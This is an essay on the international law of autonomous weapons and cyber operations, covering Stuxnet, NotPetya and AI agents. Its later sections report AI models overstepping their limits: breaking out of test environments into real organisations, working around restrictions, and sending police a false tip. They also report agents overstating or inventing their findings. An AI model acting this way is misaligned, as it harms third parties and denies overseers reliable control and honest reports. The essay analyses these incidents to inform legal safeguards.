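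Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there, and he assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms reliably, but weapons less reliably, would kill all the soldiers. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the quadcopter, since attackers must choose the feasible means that does least harm to civilians.

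One could object that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near a military target, whereas the drone shoots her because it has classified her as a target. Wood answers that only people can attack, while weapons "execute processes". The commander directs both weapons at the headquarters, expecting civilians to die but not wanting to kill them.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole operation against the headquarters is the attack, the cleaner's death is incidental harm, which the commander must weigh against the military advantage. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC believes, the drone's shot is an attack on a civilian whose status nobody checked. Cohen and Shany's defence of the pager operation also grouped many small acts of violence together, so that mistakes about individuals became an expected error rate.

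Wood is right that the lawfulness of a weapon's use depends heavily on the place, and the vehicle example supports him. It is also hard to accept that an attacker should kill ten civilians with a bomb to avoid killing four with a drone. But the commander in his bombing example has already chosen one building and knows who works there and what mistakes the drone makes, while a commander who sends drones to search a district for several hours may know none of this. Wood accepts that a drone without limits on time and area could be very dangerous, so in practice he and the ICRC are closer on weapons that search for tanks than his tone suggests.

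Wood and the ICRC still disagree sharply about weapons that search for people. Wood thinks a classifier can look for uniforms or, in a civil war, for people pointing weapons at someone. He thinks it can also recognise clear signs of surrender, such as raised hands, and says some existing systems already do. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so in his view the soldier has to make that intention clear. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states treat even a white flag as an offer to surrender, while others, including the United States, treat it only as a request to talk.

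Wounded soldiers are a harder case for Wood, because many cannot signal. He argues that a pilot overhead cannot be expected to notice every wounded enemy, but an infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear much more and has to act on it. He applies the same test to autonomous weapons, based on their distance from the fighting and the quality of their sensors. The quadcopter in his example flies through the rooms of a building, so it is much closer to the infantryman's position than the pilot's, yet he expects it to kill every soldier inside.

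## Stuxnet: a cyberweapon with its target written into the code

The Stuxnet malware reached about 100,000 computers, but its target profile was so narrow that it may have matched only one site. By contrast, a drone with an image classifier may pass hundreds of vehicles that resemble its target, and it could misidentify any of them. Stuxnet's target was almost certainly the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Journalists have since traced it to a covert American and Israeli operation, which neither government has officially acknowledged.

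### Spreading and damage

The German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), divides such an operation into three layers. In the first, the malware copies itself between ordinary computers. In the second, it changes the instructions in controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Physical damage happens only in the third, when the machinery runs in a way it cannot withstand.

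Most computers that caught Stuxnet were involved only in the first layer. On each computer, Stuxnet checked for the software that engineers use to set up a certain make of controller. If it found that software, it compared the controller and its attached equipment with a stored description. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that this description included a minimum number of motor-speed regulators from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The payload ran only if everything matched. The target profile P was therefore an intersection of several conditions, like that of Sauer's proposed mine, and each condition ruled out more of the world's factories.

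When the payload found a match, it sped the centrifuges up by about a third for fifteen minutes and then returned them to normal. About four weeks later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. Either change can shake a rotor to pieces. The operators' screens would have kept showing normal speeds.

An older version of Stuxnet, submitted to an antivirus website in 2007, already had the code for selecting what to damage, and it damaged centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. It could not spread by itself, so a person had to install it or open an infected file. Langner infers that the attackers added self-copying later because they had lost direct access to the people who carried it into the plant.

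The attackers ran servers that could send updates to infected computers. But the security company Symantec, in its 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, thought the computers that mattered most were probably offline and that the attackers had therefore built everything needed for the sabotage into the program. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, likewise note that Stuxnet needed human help to get into the plant but no real-time instructions once inside.

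### Many infections and few possible targets

By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could see only computers that contacted the attackers' servers. The infected computers' internet addresses came from more than 155 countries. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

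Stuxnet moved through shared networks and memory sticks and, as Langner points out, did not try random addresses on the internet. Contractors carried it between sites. An engineer who had worked at Natanz might connect the same laptop at a cement plant, where another contractor would pick up the infection and take it to the next customer. The attackers seem to have expected this, since infected machines reported their details back to them. In a popular version of the story, a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz, but Langner thinks this is technically impossible because an infected controller held only the payload and could not pass the malware back to a laptop.

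When a weapon spreads widely, even a small error in its target profile matters. On Symantec's figures, about 40,000 infected computers were outside Iran. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to equipment that wrongly matched the profile, the expected number of mistaken releases would be 40. At one in a million, it would be 0.04. In reality the matches would not be random, because they would depend on whether anyone else had built a plant with the same equipment. No physical damage outside Iran has come to light, which suggests that nobody had.

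The evidence of damage inside Iran is less solid than Stuxnet's reputation suggests. Using international nuclear inspectors' reports, Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, and officials close to the inspectors said up to 10% normally failed each year, or roughly 870. Iran therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it normally would in a year.

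The timing fits, and so does the code, which listed a normal motor frequency of 1,064 cycles per second, almost exactly that of Iran's centrifuges. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, also admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of them. But a bad batch of parts could have caused the same losses, and nobody outside Iran had confirmed that the plant used the two makes of regulator in the code. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose over the same months. Langner also considers the result unclear. He argues that the attackers could have wrecked far more machines at once but preferred to wear them out slowly, so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves.

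### An autonomous weapon with a fixed rule

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, argued in the Atlantic Council's *Stuxnet and the Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare* that Stuxnet was probably the first weapon to act autonomously, because "an algorithm, not a human hand" had set it off. Liivoja and Väljataga more cautiously call it "arguably" the first *highly* autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon.

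Stuxnet was new mainly because software without an operator caused physical destruction in a place that its makers could not easily reach. Calling it "first" is hard to defend in either form. No operator fires a pressure mine, and the Harpy was selecting among radars years before Stuxnet. Malware also often works without an operator, since its programmers have to write the instructions ahead of time.

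Others are more struck by how selective Stuxnet was. A speaker on Big Think describes it as a weapon sent out to find one target and harm nothing else. Healey partly agrees, since he thinks the criteria were so strict that only Iranian nuclear facilities could meet them.

Stuxnet's trigger was an automatic weapon function because it followed a fixed rule, and Stuxnet also carried out autonomous targeting once released. Whether a person had chosen the equipment it attacked depends on what the target profile in its code described. If the profile fitted only Natanz, writing it was close to entering the plant's coordinates into a missile. In that case, on the view that programmed choices are human choices made in advance, people had picked the target years before any rotor broke.

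Stuxnet's code described a configuration that a second plant could share. Langner suggests that a self-spreading Stuxnet could have got into secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. If Iran had built a hidden copy of Natanz, the payload could have damaged it even though nobody had selected it. Even at the known plant, the code and the chance movements of laptops helped determine which machines would break, much as a missile's own targeting rule helps determine which ship in a flotilla it hits. The inspectors' figures show 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges disconnected in one part of the plant, while the part next to it kept running almost as usual.

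The people who wrote the profile knew the target in great detail. Langner believes they must have tested the payload on a working replica with real uranium gas. If their knowledge went out of date, the code would usually do nothing because the target no longer matched the profile, whereas a missile sent to old coordinates would still hit whatever was there. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the older payload useless.

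The profile could not detect every change that mattered. If Iran had agreed to put the plant to purely civilian use, under full inspection, a week after Stuxnet got in, the equipment would still have matched. The attackers would have had to call off the operation themselves, and Langner argues that they had no technical means of doing so. Nothing in the malware could remove the payload from a controller, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the attackers' servers. Stuxnet did contain a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. Like the self-destruct mechanism in a scattered mine, an expiry date limits how long the danger lasts but doesn't let anyone call off the attack when circumstances change.

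### NotPetya

Healey credited Stuxnet's American designers with great care and asked whether Russian or Chinese developers would be as careful. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya. They had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program common among companies that pay tax in Ukraine, and used it to get into thousands of computers at once. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired (2018) that the malware then spread without further human help. An expert at the technology company Cisco told Greenberg that it was the fastest-spreading malware his team had seen, so nobody had much chance to step in.

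NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files. Its payload made computers unusable, and it had no test comparable to Stuxnet's for identifying whose computer it was on.

Choosing M.E.Doc was a rough form of targeting, similar to Israel's choice of Hezbollah as the buyer of the pagers. In both cases the attackers relied on a product reaching the right people. But each pager was a separate object that could explode only where someone had carried it. The choice of M.E.Doc determined where NotPetya started but not where it spread, so a foreign company with one office in Ukraine could lose computers on several continents.

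One such victim, the Danish shipping company Maersk, lost about $300 million, and ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. A White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to Greenberg, estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

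The security firm ESET, cited by Axios, estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. By that estimate, NotPetya was more geographically concentrated than Stuxnet, which had 60% of its infections in Iran. But the other 20% of NotPetya's damage would still come to about $2 billion, while a typical Stuxnet victim outside Iran had to clean an infected computer. In the earlier formula, m was close to zero for Stuxnet and close to one for NotPetya, because NotPetya would disable almost any computer it could infect. Both ran without an operator, but the people behind Stuxnet had decided in advance what it would break, while those behind NotPetya had decided little more than where it would start.

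The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate". If the law of war applied, the word "indiscriminate" mattered legally, because Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. But wiping a computer may not count as an attack.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence. Typing a command is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at its consequences. Nearly all agree that a cyber operation is an attack if its planners should expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy physical objects. For example, a program that opens a dam and drowns villagers would be an attack.

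Governments disagree about whether an operation that stops something from working but breaks nothing is an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026) compared governments' published positions in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Of the 24 states that mention the notion of attack, six take what the study calls a restrictive view, which requires physical harm or something equivalent. Twelve take an expansive view, which accepts at least some loss of function, and six are undecided. Most of the world's governments have said nothing, so a majority of twelve to six is far from settling the law.

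Israel holds one of the strictest positions on what counts as an attack. It would count shutting off the power to a military airfield as an attack if aircraft were likely to crash as a result, but not for the loss of power alone. In its published statement, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel argues that physical damage has always been part of the legal term, and that this is why states have never treated economic sanctions or some kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. France takes nearly the opposite view. It counts an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment no longer provides its service, even if the effect is temporary or reversible.

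Some positions, such as New Zealand's, are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to physical damage "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic read this as covering only permanent loss of functionality and classify its view as restrictive. However, *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, lists New Zealand among the states with a wider view.

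The choice matters because, below the threshold of attack, armed forces must still direct their operations at military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians, but the detailed rules on proportionality and precautions do not apply. If an army disables a server that runs both an enemy headquarters and a city's pension payments, but breaks no hardware, the strict view does not require its planners to weigh a month of unpaid pensions against the military gain. The ICRC regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whatever the method. Its position is persuasive for targets such as power stations, because a hospital without electricity faces the same danger whether a missile or a program caused the failure. The strict view offers a clearer line, however, because almost any interference with a computer impairs some function for a while.

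A similar problem is whether data counts as an "object". If it does, deleting it destroys an object, and civilian records have the same protection as civilian buildings. Biggio and Kastelic found that seven of the eleven states with a published position treat at least some data as an object. Two reject this because data is neither visible nor tangible, and two are undecided. The two that reject this still accept that tampering with data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things, as changing the blood types in a hospital's records could.

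Broken centrifuges are physical damage on any of these views. For the tens of thousands of other infections, the distinction between spreading and damage matters legally. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* analyses an imaginary program, much like Stuxnet, that slows down every computer it enters but destroys only one kind of military equipment. It concludes that spreading is not an attack on the civilian computers as long as it causes no more than inconvenience, so the program is not indiscriminate by nature. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reaches the same conclusion about malware like Stuxnet. *Scenario 10* adds that a working "kill switch", which lets the attacker stop the spread, would strengthen the argument that the program is not indiscriminate. Stuxnet apparently had no such immediate way to stop spreading.

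Brown and Metcalf (2014), two former legal advisers to American cyber forces, were less comfortable. In *Easier Said Than Done*, they accept that Stuxnet was a weapon but remark that ordinary lawful weapons do not copy themselves and accidentally spread into civilian life. They also warn against drawing general lessons from Stuxnet, because most cyber operations cause no physical damage.

NotPetya was closer to that pattern. Under the expansive view, it was an attack because it disabled whole companies. Under the strict view, the answer may depend on what repairs were needed. The first Tallinn Manual accepted loss of function as damage if someone has to replace physical components. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk said it had spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers. But a wiped computer will often work again once someone reinstalls its software, and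 Maersk may have bought new machines because that was faster. It would be odd for the operation's legality to depend on that choice, so the better question under either view is what the attackers should have expected when they released NotPetya.

### Whether the law of war applied

IHL applies only if there was an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in one since 2014, so IHL very probably covered NotPetya, at least in Ukraine. But in 2009 and 2010, Iran was not openly fighting the United States or Israel.

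Some lawyers argue that any use of armed force between states starts an international armed conflict, and that wrecking a thousand centrifuges by computer is as much armed force as blowing them up. Others doubt that secret sabotage with no known casualties is enough, particularly when the victim plays it down, as Iran did when its nuclear chief claimed that his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm. On the first view, the dispute over loss of function matters even more, because the meaning of "attack" may help determine whether a conflict exists as well as which rules govern it.

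If IHL did apply, the attackers also had to establish that Natanz was a military objective. Iran maintained that it was enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, while the United States and its allies suspected a weapons programme. The code could recognise a group of centrifuges with great precision, but it could not determine how the uranium would eventually be used. If IHL did not apply, other rules, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states, still limited what the attackers could do to Iran. But Article 57 would not have required them to verify the plant's purpose or check whether anyone else had a similar plant.

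## AI agents in cyber operations: choosing targets while running

Stuxnet's makers wrote a description of the equipment they wanted to break, and the code compared each controller with it. An AI agent, a program usually built around a large language model, can start with only a goal in ordinary words, which it pursues by using other software. If a commander told one to stop the enemy's air-defence network from working tonight, the order would describe a result but not identify any computers to attack.

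### From a target profile to a goal

The agent works in a loop. It surveys the part of the network it can reach, and the model turns the findings into several possible next steps. The model picks one, other software carries it out, and the result becomes new input for the model.

An AI agent's user sets only a goal, not a target profile. Which machines the agent will break into or damage depends on that goal, the model's weights and what the agent finds along the way, so nobody can list them at launch. If an agent had five sensible options at each of eight steps, it could follow 5⁸ = 390,625 routes, too many for a lawyer to check one by one.

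OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT models, uses this ability to define "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

An agent is easier to examine than an image classifier in one respect, because many models write out their reasoning as they work. Investigators can read an agent's stated reasons for moving from one machine to the next. But the text appears only while the agent runs, so it is more useful to a supervisor or a court than to the commander deciding whether to launch. It also may not accurately reflect the computation behind the choice.

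### The Cyber Grand Challenge and MonsterMind

Programs were choosing among opponents before language models could. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven teams each entered a program that no one could intervene in during the contest. The programs had to defend copies of the same software, which contained hidden flaws. Each program looked for the flaws, repaired its own copies, chose which of its six rivals to attack, and tried to exploit the flaws in their copies.

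A competing program's score for each piece of software was roughly A × S × E. A measured, from 0 to 1, how well the program's own copy of the software kept working. S was 2 if no rival had broken into that copy and 1 if one had. E was 1 plus the share of rivals the program had broken into, so breaking into three of the six gave 1.5. Mayhem, from a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize.

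The choice of rival was real but legally harmless, because DARPA had cut the contest off from the internet and every opponent had agreed to take part.

MonsterMind, if it existed as described, would have had a much wider choice of targets. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency documents, alleged that the agency was developing a program of this name to detect and block incoming cyberattacks automatically. There were signs that it might also strike back immediately at the source. Snowden warned that an attacker in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the United States would hit back at a Russian hospital. There is no public evidence that MonsterMind ever struck back.

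In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Vignard used both examples to ask when an "automated" response to a cyber threat becomes an autonomous one. Network defences already react too fast for people to watch or control them in real time, so the lack of a human in the loop is not enough to distinguish the two. Vignard expects machine learning to mark the difference.

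Users can foresee the effect of a fixed rule more easily than the output of a trained model, but this distinction is less useful for targeting. A filter that blocks traffic from a hostile address changes only the defender's own network and selects nobody to harm. If the same rule also disabled the computer at that address, it would perform autonomous targeting even without machine learning, because the attacker's route would determine which computer it hit. Before a response interferes with someone else's computer, somebody needs to judge whether that computer is a lawful target.

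### Who chose the targets in an AI-run espionage campaign

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model, Claude, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

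Human operators chose which organisations to attack. Once an operator entered a target, Claude surveyed its network with hardly any guidance. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. The operators approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes on a review.

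Those percentages measure shares of the work, and a person who makes one decision in a hundred may still make the one that matters in law. People picked the organisation, but Claude picked many of the machines within it. Once inside a network, it worked out which credentials opened which systems and moved further in through what the company calls "self-directed targeting". Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

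This division of labour may not matter much when the operation is spying on a company, but it would matter a great deal if the target were a power company that supplied both an army base and a city, because the choice between two machines could determine whether the base or the city lost electricity.

The operators also relied on the agent's own reports, which were often wrong. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including credentials that did not work. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Someone who spends two minutes reviewing such a report could easily approve a break-in based on false information, much as a Spider operator with only a tripwire signal might fire at the wrong person.

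### Zero Energy

A year later, models could get through a well-defended network with no human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of this one planted none. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the builders spent five months on the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

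| OpenAI model | Runs that solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about this particular network, because such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%. But the conditions favoured the models, since AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

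The testers planted no route, so they did not set the order in which the models took over machines. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Every machine in the simulation belonged to the exercise, so the test could measure whether a model reached its goal but not whether it would leave a hospital's server alone on the way.

### Agents that reached real organisations

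Some accidents are evidence on that second point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

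In each case, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt did not limit where the model could look.

In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. In another exercise, a model released malicious software that it expected only a fictional company to install. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used one of them to get into a security firm it had not planned to attack. When a third model could not reach its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one.

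The confusion over the shared name resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where planners mistook one building for another. In that case a person had entered the coordinates, whereas nobody had picked the real company, and the people running the test did not know that the agent could reach it.

The models did not reliably stop when they found signs that a target was real. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The model that had scanned 9,000 targets stopped after finding that its victim had no connection with the exercise. It was the newest of the three models involved, which is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

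The frequency of such incidents is hard to estimate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may never have had a working internet connection. The search also missed a January incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed in September. In a set of AISI tests where the testers deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A commander could not safely use either figure as an error rate, because the rate depends so heavily on the task and the surrounding network.

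Agents can also overstep on tasks that don't involve breaking into systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts such cases into four categories, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access restriction, or got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

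Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model chose to send the police a tip, which was false. The model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later.

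The company attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A list of prohibitions therefore protects people only if its author foresaw the harmful act and the agent cannot get around the list.

None of these events was an attack in an armed conflict. The 2025 campaign was espionage outside any war, Zero Energy was a simulation, and the other cases were accidents during tests or Anthropic's internal work. Stealing data or sending a false tip would probably not meet the legal definition of an attack even in wartime.

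### Judging harm to systems unknown at launch

In a war, an agent ordered to stop an air-defence network might disable the radars' software, or it might shut down a substation that powers both the radars and a hospital. The substation could be a military objective, but patients might die, so someone would have to weigh their deaths against the military advantage and ask whether a less harmful option was feasible. The commander has judged how useful it would be to disable the radars, but nobody has weighed that against the danger to the patients, because the agent found the substation only after launch.

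Computers that an agent passes through on the way to its target, such as those of an internet provider or a maintenance contractor, raise a similar problem. If the agent causes only inconvenience, this is probably not an attack on them, just as Stuxnet's spread was probably not an attack on the computers it merely infected. But an agent that improvises may also break something. If each machine it enters carries an independent 2% chance of damage to a civilian system, the chance of at least one such accident after 50 machines is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

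An agent compares badly with Stuxnet on most of the five questions. The model's own analysis triggers the harmful action. The user supplies a goal instead of a target profile, and the agent may work for many hours on any network it can reach, so the user can know little about what it will hit. An agent may be easier to stop, however, once someone notices the problem. One that depends on a model on remote servers halts when someone cuts the link, and Anthropic could shut down the spies' accounts. A copy running entirely inside an enemy network may be out of reach.

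Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, discusses how to balance proportionality against "the need for speed" in a 2020 article, which also became a chapter in the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. In earlier work on autonomous weapons in general, he proposed a standard called "dynamic diligence". Specially trained staff would keep adjusting how people and the machine work together and repeatedly assess what the machine does. They would also limit its operating time, range and expected civilian harm, and change those limits as conditions changed.

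A cyber agent would have to be limited by network instead of range, since physical distance means little online. For example, a military could let the agent survey one enemy network freely but require a person's approval before it accessed any system that controls electricity or water.

Such approvals don't have to slow an operation much. In the espionage example, ten minutes of review after an hour's work would add about 17% to the time, and two minutes after four hours would add less than 1%. The reviews would be more useful if the reviewer had independent information about who owned the next machine and what else depended on it. Something outside the agent would also need to enforce the limits, given how often Claude worked around restrictions.

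### Reviewing a tool and reviewing an agent

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a legal check long before launch. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons reviews, discuss how to review autonomous cyber tools in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection. They write that cyber tools have "an inherent tendency towards autonomous functionality", so reviewers can expect to find autonomy in ordinary tools as well as exotic ones.

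Someone reviewing a rifle can leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who will fire it, but this is less satisfactory if the weapon does part of the targeting. Copeland has argued in other work for a "functional" review, in which the reviewer identifies the targeting tasks that a system performs and tests the system against the rules that govern those tasks.

Such a review works well for a tool built for one target. With something like Stuxnet, reviewers could read the conditions in the code, run the payload on a replica of the plant and check that it did nothing when a condition was not met. A general agent has no such list of conditions. The same model may repair a network or break into one, depending on its instructions, the software it can use and what it finds. Even twelve successes in Zero Energy would give a reviewer evidence about only one network.

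A simulation may also mislead the reviewer about how an agent would behave in a real conflict. Before Claude Mythos 5 released its malicious software, it wrote in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated. A model's inferences about its situation can change its behavior, so good conduct in a test is only partial evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

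Reviews may also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year. If an army put a newer model into an approved agent, the agent could become a much more capable weapon, and the army would have good reason to review it again.

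Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so an army could hardly avoid a review by buying every part of an agent off the shelf. Some militaries might still doubt that they had a weapon to review if they used the same kinds of parts as the spies of 2025, who relied on a commercial model and mostly open-source security tools. The most workable approach is probably to review an agent together with fixed limits on its model version, tools, networks and permitted actions. These limits would make the agent more like a tool for one target, but would remove some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

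### Striking back

Cyber defence within a military's own network generally raises fewer legal problems than offence. Active cyber defence can also interfere with the computers from which an intruder operates. If a counterstrike amounts to an attack, it carries the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as a first strike.

Those duties may be harder to perform in defence. An attacker can study a chosen target for months, but a defender learns which computer to strike only when the hostile traffic arrives. That computer may belong to a clinic whose staff don't know that an intruder is using it. A warship's gun destroys the incoming missile itself, whereas a cyber counterstrike hits a machine that may also have many other uses.

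An attacker running a campaign that lasts days can easily wait two minutes for a human review, but a defender cannot if an intruder can wipe a server in thirty seconds. This is the best argument for letting software strike back by itself. But the defender can often remove the urgency by disconnecting the server or blocking the traffic. If that would work, it is hard to see why the law should accept an automatic strike on an unidentified computer. The case for an automatic strike is stronger when the threatened system cannot safely go offline, such as the radar that guides a ship's defences.

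A defender has evidence that a particular computer is currently taking part in an attack, while planners of an offensive operation may lack such evidence. But it does not show who owns the computer or who else depends on it, and the defender may have only seconds to find out.

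## Where draft treaties and military rules draw the line

Whether a set of rules covers a weapon depends on how the rules describe what they regulate. The American rules on autonomous weapons, for example, do not apply to a program that strikes back at an intruder's computer within seconds, even though it selects its target without an operator. The three most important descriptions are the one that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed in September 2026, the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and the one in the ICRC's proposals for a treaty. Only the directive is in force, and it binds only the American military.

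### The expert group's description, phrase by phrase

For two and a half years the group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as delegations argued over it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its wording replaces the earlier drafts.

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

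"Operating together" replaced an earlier phrase about "functionally integrated" components. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Aurel Sari, the law professor who also wrote about the exploding pagers, explains the difference. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they may still operate together. In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, a different sensor may find the target each time, so it may be impossible to list in advance which parts make up the weapon. States might then have to put equipment that is not itself a weapon through the legal review in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. In den Bosch told delegations that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and the ordinary meaning of the words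 supports him.

"Capable of" means that a weapon's abilities matter more than its use. Hours before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch said for the record that these words apply to everything after them, according to a United Nations transcript. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function is relevant, and the group had declined proposals based on either. On the chair's reading, the Brimstone missile's ability to search an area matters even when its crew aims it at a single vehicle. The American directive could treat that use as semi-autonomous.

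In September 2025 the draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target", and a few delegations insisted on adding "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Because "and" joins the verbs, adding a third would exclude a weapon that does only two of these things. A manufacturer could argue that the officer who loaded the description of a tank had already identified the target and left the machine only to select and engage it. In den Bosch restored the verb in the next draft and added a subparagraph to address the concern that it would narrow the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under that subparagraph, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets.

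As Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In ordinary usage, to select is to choose among alternatives by some criterion. With an autonomous weapon, an operator typically chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon finds a particular vehicle. No weapon does all the selecting by itself if "select" covers both steps, but a definition covering only the second would leave out the operator's choice of category.

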